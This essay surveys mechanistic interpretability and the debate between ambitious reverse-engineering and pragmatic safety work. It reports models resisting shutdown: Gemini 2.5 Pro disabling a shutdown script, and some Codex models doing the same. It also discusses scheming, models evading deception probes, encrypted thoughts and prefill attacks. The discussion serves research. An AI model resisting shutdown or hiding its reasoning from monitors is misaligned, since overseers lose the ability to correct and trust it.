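# Near-term spinoffs from long-horizon mechanistic interpretability research

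## What reverse-engineering a neural network means, and what counts as a spinoff

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. The field exists because nobody designs those inner workings. Developers choose a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network does its job well. Even the people who ran the training usually don't know what procedure the finished parameters carry out.

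Some researchers want to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, recovering the whole procedure a network follows in terms a person can understand. Supporters often call this ambitious mechanistic interpretability. The work may take decades, and it may never be finished. One argument for pursuing it anyway is that researchers develop methods along the way for inspecting, comparing and altering AI models, and these methods could make the models safer within a few years. Critics answer that people who want such methods should build them directly, which would take fewer resources.

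### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its parameters, applies a simple non-linear rule, and passes on a new list. The list that one layer computes for one piece of text is called an activation, and researchers loosely call each entry a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models including Pythia-70M, where the list has 512 entries. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions.

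The natural first attempt at an explanation, finding what makes each neuron respond, mostly fails because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Biological neurons do this too. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) describe the neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, which also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

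A better unit is the feature, a pattern in activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a legal term or a closing bracket. The working assumption is that each feature is a direction in activation space, and that the feature is stronger the further the activation reaches in that direction. The classic evidence comes from lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this picture at length in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they considered three definitions of "feature" but were reluctant to commit to any of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, cite work showing that some models do not represent every concept as a direction.

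### Superposition

If features are directions, a layer with 512 neurons can hold only 512 that are exactly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store many more features than this by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: red, green and blue. Space the three directions evenly around a circle:

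$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The activation for a colour is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the amount of its feature. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, gives the activation (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each, gives the same activation, because the first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and green and blue cancel in the second. The colour therefore can't be recovered from the activation alone.

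The ambiguity goes away if at most two of the three features are ever active together, because every activation then corresponds to exactly one colour. But the layer then cannot represent salmon or white, since both need all three features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at any moment. Language is plausibly sparse in this way, since most text has nothing to do with most topics.

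To recover a feature from an activation, we measure how far the activation points along that feature's direction. For purple, red and blue are both 1, so the activation is (1/2, −√3/2), and the measurements are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for blue and −1 for green. The ReLU, a common non-linear rule, then replaces negative numbers with zero. This correctly leaves red and blue on and green off, but red and blue are at half their true strength. This kind of error is called interference, and it happens when features are packed too close together.

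Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two neurons. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear what carries over to real models. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true or just useful.

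### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

If real models do use superposition, their features are present in the activations but mixed together, and somebody has to unmix them without a list of what to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

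$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the activation, and *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The list *f* holds the strength of every feature in the dictionary; it is much longer than *x*, and most of its entries should be zero. The columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the feature directions. Training minimizes the loss, which has two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations from thousands of features at once, too many for anyone to interpret. The reconstruction error is also needed, because minimizing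 the penalty alone would switch every feature off.

The two terms conflict even when there is only one feature. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an example in which the feature's true value is 1 and λ = 1, so the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*. A perfect copy has a loss of 1, but the loss is lowest, at 3/4, when *f* = 1/2, so the SAE learns to understate the feature by half. Newer designs, including the one that He and colleagues used, penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.

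SAEs find things that look like features. Cunningham and colleagues found one in a Pythia model that responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it from the activations reduced the model's prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction. Other features in the same dictionary covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and in "don't". The dictionary depends on the training data, though. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on general text, but had one when trained on text formatted as chat.

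The bigger worry is that the SAE doesn't fully rebuild the model's activations. Researchers measure this by running the original model with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones and seeing how much worse it performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, with an SAE of 16 million features inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Those 16 million features therefore explain a considerably weaker model. Whatever makes the real model better is in the part the SAE failed to rebuild, which remains unexplained and could also include a dangerous behaviour.

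Much of the SAE's error can be predicted from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which suggests that the SAE is missing something structured. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that a good part of this "dark matter" consists of ordinary features that the SAE never learned. A bigger dictionary reduces the error but takes more compute to train, and in the extreme it would have one entry for every piece of data and explain nothing.

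### Circuits, and what a complete account would be

Features are parts of a network, and a circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out one task. One well-studied circuit completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". Researchers found it in 2022, and it involved over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the circuit left out the model's other main type of component.

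Researchers find out which parts of a model belong to a circuit by swapping activations between runs. They run the model on "the capital of Italy is", save the activation of one component, and paste it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this across components gives a candidate circuit, and researchers then check whether the circuit alone behaves like the whole model on the task. Often it does so only on average, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model well over a whole dataset but poorly on individual sentences.

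Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, whether of a car engine or a neural network, into three steps: breaking the object into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. They count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Achieving a practical goal is much easier than predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

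Satisfying the first half could provide a kind of guarantee that testing cannot. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants to be able to say that a model will *never* lie, or never manipulate its users. Tests cover only the inputs that testers think of, but researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one, and so possibly account for everything the model might do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

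Gao admits that "full understanding" has no rigorous definition, but he thinks progress towards it is measurable. In one of his tests, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, calculate what the activations would be if the explanations were true, put those values into the model, and see whether it still performs. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. A commenter under his post doubts that full understanding makes sense as a goal, because a model contains far more detail than a human can hold, and answering even one question correctly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns the answer. The commenter adds that if the goal is only to get more robust answers than before, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic alternative.

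### Probes, steering vectors and fair tests

Much work on model internals requires neither a dictionary nor a circuit. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that reads one property off activations. To train one, a researcher records activations on texts with and without the property, then fits a formula that separates the two groups. This takes little compute, but probes detect only properties the researcher already had in mind, and they find correlations. Olah gives the example of an image model in which a probe can find a "dog head detector" in a layer where the model has so far detected only snouts, fur and eyes.

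A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. A common way to find one is to take two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the activation for one from the activation for the other. SAE features can also supply directions, and He and colleagues used them to push models towards refusing requests.

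To test such methods, researchers build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, and check whether a method finds it. Some authors instead use the term as biologists do, for a standard specimen that many laboratories study, like the fruit fly. A model organism often serves as a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones. A baseline is the simpler or less resource-intensive method that a new tool has to beat. For a tool that reads activations, a fair baseline may well be a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, such as asking the model questions.

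### Three kinds of spinoff

A spinoff is a useful product of a research programme that is not the programme's own goal. Mechanistic interpretability's long-term goal is a complete account of how a network computes, so a neater account of a circuit in a toy model is progress towards that goal. It becomes a spinoff when someone puts it to practical use, such as catching a fault in a model before release.

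The most obvious kind of spinoff is a tool that other people can use. Examples include SAE dictionaries and attribution graphs, which show the features that influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. A tool is fairly easy to judge, at least in principle, by comparing it with a baseline on a task.

A spinoff can also be a fact about models that stays useful regardless of the method used to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how researchers using SAEs to study why models make things up found features that track whether a model has any facts about the person or thing under discussion. Steering with those features could make a model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The team values this result more as evidence that SAEs can lead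 to unexpected discoveries than for what it reveals about invented answers.

Researchers who spend years studying the insides of networks also acquire skills they can use elsewhere. The same DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it could not reconcile finishing the task with allowing the shutdown, and reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time. The team did not examine the model's activations, so if this work counts as a spinoff of interpretability research, it is because of the researchers' habits of mind, which the team concedes are hardly unique to the field.

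For all three kinds of spinoff, the argument depends on the counterfactual share, which is the part of a spinoff's value that would not have appeared, or would have appeared later, without the programme. This share is easy to overstate. For example, a steering vector made from two prompts is useful, but someone with no interest in reverse-engineering might have thought of it.

### The dispute, and why timelines matter

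The disagreement became public on 3 December 2025, when Neel Nanda posted the DeepMind team's announcement that it had moved from complete reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which means picking a safety problem first and then using whatever method solves it, starting with the simplest. The team cited, among other things, disappointing progress on the ambitious goal. Within days Gao defended that goal in a personal capacity, arguing that deep understanding is more likely to hold up when models change. The two sides disagree mainly about which approach additional researchers should work on. The DeepMind team calls ambitious work one bet among several and does not want it to stop, and Gao accepts that less ambitious work can bring more immediate value.

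Much of that depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and takes the possibility of AGI in two to five years seriously enough to favour work that would help in that window. If AGI comes in five years and the complete account of a network in thirty, only the programme's spinoffs can help make the first such systems safe. If AGI is forty years off, the complete account could arrive in time to help. The team would still want quick feedback in that case, because it thinks that long projects without intermediate tests tend to go wrong however much time there is.

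## The case for continuing: unfinished understanding already pays

Defenders of the reverse-engineering programme can argue that an incomplete account of a network is already worth having. The argument has four premises:

1. Partial understanding of neural networks yields tools for inspecting and changing them.
2. Those tools become useful within a few years.
3. Without the programme, the tools would have come later or not at all.
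4. Continuing keeps open the chance of a much larger payoff from a complete account.

Proponents of this argument differ on how much the spinoffs justify. The most modest claim is that they are a bonus, and that the complete account is what justifies the programme. A stronger claim is that they are insurance, because they make the work useful even if AGI arrives early. The strongest is that the spinoffs alone would make the programme worth funding, even if everyone knew it would never finish.

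These claims need very different evidence. Calling the spinoffs a bonus requires hardly any. Calling them insurance requires evidence that the tools will work on the models companies deploy before AGI arrives. Calling them sufficient justification requires evidence that the tools are valuable enough to justify all the money and effort spent on the programme, even compared with what the same researchers could have built by working on tools directly.

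### Understanding as the main prize

Gao treats spinoffs as a bonus at most. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he concedes that full understanding might be impossible but defends the attempt as a big bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

One benefit of interpretability is that it makes it easier to find out what is going on inside a model. A programmer with a faulty program can add print statements, which display a value at a chosen point, and run it again. Each run gives only a little information, and the picture that builds up can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and look at everything in it, which Gao says quickly exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. He thinks the difference matters most when outside behaviour can't settle the question. For example, an honest model and a scheming one, which only pretends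 to share its developers' goals, could give the same answers on every test.

Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. He compares using a safety method nobody understands to fixing broken software by toggling settings until it runs. The fix may hold, but nobody can tell when it will fail. Someone who knows why a method works can better predict which changes would break it. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

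This is a good argument for knowing why a safety method works, but a weaker one for expecting facts about today's models to apply to very different ones. Olah suggested in 2023 that they might apply, because the same features and circuits may appear in many separately trained networks, which he calls universality. If so, each feature that researchers identify would help them understand future models. If not, he compares their position to that of biologists in a world where every species has cells with different organelles. Those biologists might give up on studying cells in general and concentrate on a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick a few important models and hope that they stop changing every year. Olah expects universality to hold to some extent, but his evidence comes mostly from image models.

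Olah starts with tiny parts of a network instead of safety questions because people who start with a big hypothesis easily find false support for it, as in his dog head example. Researchers can check claims about a small enough circuit almost as they would check mathematics. He doesn't expect them to work at that level forever, just as mathematicians seldom work from axioms, but he wants them to be able to fall back on it when a larger claim is in doubt.

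His example of a small mechanism with large effects is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Induction heads can cause a visible bump in the curve of a model's error during training.

Olah hopes to rule out dangerous behaviour altogether, and he also thinks the structure inside networks is beautiful enough to be worth studying even if safety concerns were less pressing. His case relies very little on spinoffs.

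### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main evidence that the programme is making progress is his own team's work at OpenAI. SAEs give researchers cleaner features, but the computations that link those features remain only partly understood. A weight is a parameter that sets the strength of one connection in a network. In an ordinary (dense) network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent such dense connections from forming by training models in which most weights are zero.

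Their models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer as training continues. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, training favors models that don't spread one concept over many neurons.

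The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In another, it has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines the code that should follow. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze everything else in the model at its average activation. They counted individual neurons and channels as nodes, and nonzero weights as edges.

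The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. They were also necessary for the task, since performance collapsed when the researchers disabled only the circuit.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation opened and copies the type of mark from that position, which makes the matching mark the more likely next token.

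A circuit for closing lists shows what such an explanation can be used for. In Python, a list inside another list can end with two closing brackets, while a flat list ends with one. The model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. With *k* opening brackets among *n* tokens and a threshold *t*, the rule is roughly:

$$\text{close with two brackets if}\quad \frac{k}{n}>t$$

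Suppose *t* is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and the model would wrongly write only one. A flat list needs one closing bracket, but if a comment before it contains a stray opening bracket, 2 brackets in 12 tokens average about 0.17, and the model would wrongly write two.

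The researchers tried both tricks on the model, and both worked. The long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. The team's partial understanding of an unusual model was therefore useful in a small but real way, because it led them to a fault in ordinary ones. Someone testing dense models on long lists might have found the same fault.

In his essay, Gao compares these circuits with a 2022 circuit that completes sentences about Alice and Bob and has two dozen or more attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand one in a day. The comparison favours the new work, though, because Gao's team built new models to be easier to explain, while the 2022 researchers were explaining a model that already existed. Gao acknowledges this in a footnote,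 and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team has also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and Gao says that even in sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models.

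To extend the work to existing models, the team tried training a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark, edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single mark instead, and used a bridge to apply the same change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

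These results are preliminary and come from a dense model with four layers. The researchers suggest that a bridged model could cover one important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, and that this could support a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe to use. That would be a valuable spinoff that doesn't require understanding the whole model, but it is still a proposal. The researchers also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit what the whole programme could achieve.

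### Spinoffs as insurance

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, makes the insurance claim most clearly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he describes a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI. He wants something like an MRI scan for models that could reliably diagnose problems such as a tendency to deceive, and he would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years. But he thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

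On those dates the scan comes too late, but Amodei argues that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves people's ability to see inside models and find what is wrong with them. Anthropic therefore set a nearer goal, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argues for restricting chip exports to China, partly because a one- or two-year lead over China would give interpretability more time.

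His evidence that partial understanding helps is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some of them using interpretability tools productively. He admits that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value. For example, Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3%. That may be enough to catch a problem whose features are among those found, but it can't show that a model has no dangerous features.

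People on the pragmatic side accept much of this. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda had already moved away from hoping for complete reverse-engineering. According to the episode's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Nanda and Amodei therefore agree that partial understanding is useful, though they can still disagree about whether aiming for complete understanding is a good way to get it.

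In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), who studies language and AI at Stanford, considers what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. In the near term, he would rely on large teams to test the model by trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he thinks such tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise and people try harder to get around them.

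Amodei wants early tools in case a complete account of how models work comes too late. Early tools matter less to Potts, who wants a deeper method ready for when the current ones stop working. His plan therefore depends less on having a safety success story, which he says he can't yet point to.

### Spinoffs as enough in themselves

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the question, comes closest to claiming that spinoffs alone justify the programme. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) compares the field to a tree that will bear fruit "in both expected and unexpected ways". The expected benefits include tools for tracing a fault to its cause inside a model, comparing a model before and after training, and editing out unwanted behaviour.

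One of the essay's examples is the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the chatbot extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before release that the model felt "off". Goodfire thinks good interpretability tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to a specific change and its cause. This is a guess, as Goodfire doesn't show that any existing tool would have caught the problem.

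Some benefits of interpretability research are harder to plan for. Goodfire compares interpretability to the microscope, which is useful for diagnosis but mattered more because it deepened our understanding of biology, which led to new methods in other fields. The company has already found that the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, reveal where a species sits on the tree of life.

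The essay's main goal is a fundamental science of neural networks, but most of the benefits it lists wouldn't require a complete account. It never says that the programme would be worth funding with no hope of completion. It estimates that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. If that is right, the spinoffs don't have to be worth very much to cover the cost.

Potts gives better examples of benefits that have already arrived. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Researchers who studied how transformers track word order found more scalable methods, which helped models handle very long texts.

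Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include free-form analysis guided by intuition, which almost any engineer improving a network would do. Many of his examples therefore don't show that anyone needed to attempt a complete reverse-engineering. Induction heads are the best candidate for a spinoff of that attempt, because Anthropic's researchers found these mechanisms for copying and matching sequences in 2021 while laying the foundations of their reverse-engineering work. But Potts doesn't argue that nobody else would have found them soon afterwards, and they led to an improvement in models' capabilities, not in safety.

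Relying on spinoffs to justify the programme could also change which research survives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when interpretability has to compete with cheaper black-box methods, the work that survives is whatever beats them, whether or not it produced understanding. The post is aimed at pragmatic interpretability, but the warning also applies to anyone who asks funders to judge the ambitious programme by its tools.

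### Whether the large payoff is attainable

The argument also depends on a complete account being possible, or at least one much better than today's partial accounts. The commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who doubts that full understanding makes sense as a goal also has doubts about the fallback goal of getting answers far more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about the fallback, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. Self-repair means that when a researcher disables part of a network, other parts may compensate, so an important component can look unimportant. Negative heads are attention heads that make the model's eventual answer less likely, and an explanation that leaves them out can seem to work while missing part of the mechanism.

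The commenter objects that the fallback is pragmatic work under another name. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the programme by the size of its final benefits, but less of a problem for the research itself. The commenter likes most of the projects Gao describes, thinks many of them are more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems, and suspects that they and Gao may not disagree much about what to do.

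Another commenter defends the larger goal without requiring perfection. Many safety methods find a warning signal and then try to make it go away. Suppose developers train a model until a probe for deception stops going off. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them in a way the probe doesn't detect. Developers can slow this down by using the signal only to choose between training methods, instead of training on it directly, but the pressure towards concealment remains. The commenter thinks this limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can be. Deeper understanding should be less limited, because developers could find and correct the cause of the signal, and because a model might find it harder to hide. A third commenter adds that in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts, leaving overseers nothing to read.

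Amodei has the same worry about training against interpretability tools. He wants developers to treat them like a hidden exam, whose results mean something only if nobody has trained the model on the questions. He advises companies to be very hesitant to train their production models on features or circuits. Even repeatedly checking a model during training and adjusting the training in response would gradually weaken the test. Goodfire's later essay *intentional design* instead presents interpretability as the key to steering how models are trained. Whether Amodei's objection applies there depends on how directly the training uses what the tools detect.

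The concealment argument supports the case for complete understanding but weakens the case for spinoffs as insurance. Probes and feature-based audits are also warning signals, so they could lose their value once developers train against them. The commenter who made the argument is also defending a long project, and considers a research agenda "promising" if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited now. They find it plausible that AGI is more than a few years away. Someone who expects AGI in two years has much less reason to accept that standard.

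## The case for building safety tools directly

Even if the reverse-engineering programme produces useful tools, it may be an inefficient way to get them. A researcher who spends five years on a complete account of neural networks may find a good monitoring method along the way, but might have found a better one in a year by looking for it directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which once pursued complete reverse-engineering, has made this argument in the most detail.

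### Proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with a problem that must be solved for AGI to go well, which it calls a North Star. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. Researchers then pick a proxy task, such as getting a current model that already behaves differently in tests to stop doing so. The paper considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the North Star.

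Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, worked this way on the problem of misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove from training data, such as a hint that the model is in training. They set up a case where every training example contained such a cue, and tried to stop the model learning from it without changing the data. Several methods failed before they succeeded by deleting the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. Because they had fixed the goal in advance, they could tell that the earlier methods had failed.

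Good results on a proxy task can also be misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models writing something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

A commenter under the post worries that today's models are too easy a test. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, but the commenter expects smarter ones to recognise the trick and would rather test it on a model organism that already knows about prefill attacks. Another commenter agrees that this makes sense for testing one specific property expected in future models, but doubts that open-ended exploration of artificial models would teach researchers much. If the first commenter is right,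 tools built directly for today's models may be less useful than their test results suggest.

### The regret about sparse autoencoders

The team learned to value proxy tasks partly through its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It hoped that SAEs would provide an interpretable version of any activation, and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one. New designs improved the score, but the team couldn't say what a researcher could do with an error of 10% that they couldn't do with an error of 20%.

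In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team made progress when it asked what it could do with SAEs. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but usually did worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team then cut back its SAE research because it thought the technique was useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

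This is good evidence that the team should have tested SAEs on practical tasks earlier. It is weaker evidence against the reverse-engineering programme, because the reconstruction score was also a poor measure of understanding. Leo Gao's test replaces a feature's real activations with those that a written explanation predicts. It would also have shown how little the SAEs explained, without measuring their usefulness. The work did give the team a tool for discovering the unexpected, though the team had set out to build something else.

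### The simplest method first

The team's other main rule is what it calls "method minimalism." Researchers should first try asking the model questions, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector, and move on to something more elaborate only when these fail. Simple methods are quick to try, so researchers learn more per hour. Complicated methods have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and companies are less likely to run them on their products. The team says it would still be delighted if ambitious reverse-engineering produced a complex method that verifiably worked on an important task.

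Its main example is Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line terminal, and a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before the model had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the script even after the user had asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda told Wiblin that the result worried him at first, though his manager thought it was boring.

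A colleague of Nanda's read the model's written reasoning and found two lines of thought. One was about the conflict between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown. The other was that the maths was so easy, and the situation so artificial, that dealing with the script might be the real task. In both cases the model seemed to be guessing what the user wanted. Nanda compares it to a coding agent on his laptop that postpones an update by half an hour when it is ten minutes from finishing a job.

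The model stopped resisting when the prompt gave the shutdown priority, and when the team told it that another model would take over the work. It also complied when the team said they would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one. If the model had been trying to preserve itself, that message should have made it resist more.

The experiment matters because a model's written reasoning can be misleading. Nanda describes a study in which researchers asked models which of two chemical elements had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave inconsistent answers and made up an argument for each, without mentioning that the order had affected their answers.

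The team's fix doesn't work on every model. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team could not examine those models' internals, but speculates that models trained for coding may treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

The investigation was also easier because Gemini wrote down its reasons, which a model scheming against its developers might not do. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes the case as a first attempt at an easier version of the problem it cares about, which is finding out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. The team thinks interpretability suits this problem because researchers only need enough evidence about one incident. Proving that a model would never scheme would require far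 more completeness and precision, which the team considers weak points of interpretability.

### Limits on curiosity

The team wants some projects to start with exploration instead of a task. Researchers should then study capable models doing something interesting, such as deceiving a user, and set a time limit, ideally two weeks. After that, they look for an objective test of what they have found, which has to involve more than their own tools. For example, finding a feature whose label suggests that the model has noticed it is being tested is weaker evidence than building a direction from prompts about tests and showing that it changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. If the researchers can't find a test after one extension, the team advises dropping the project.

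Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, works in a similar way but is more relaxed about time. He finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. Eventually they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character, which raised the practical question of whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate.

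A strict two-week limit might have ended this project before it produced any results. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is among the first to study the internals of new frontier models, where there is more to discover by chance. That may be right, but it's hard to check because nobody knows what researchers would have found if they had continued the projects they abandoned after two weeks.

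The team's larger concession is that the value of basic science may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few discoveries could be worth more than all the others combined, and that time limits might prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much to prioritise this work. They still want additional researchers to be pragmatic, because they think people enjoy curiosity-driven science so much that it attracts more of them than its value justifies. But they admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Their advice partly depends on that, since an extra researcher usually adds more to a neglected project than to a crowded one.

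### Harsher critics

Other critics think interpretability has produced very little of value compared with direct work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might help and rejected most of them. He argues that, in general, some other method could probably do better at any job interpretability could do. He predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a GPT model deceiving people, it would most likely have found the deception with ordinary prompts.

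Segerie's example of a working safety tool is the filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It compares each new image with a list of forbidden concepts and blocks the image if it is too similar. The filter is crude, but Segerie says interpretability had not offered anything more convenient.

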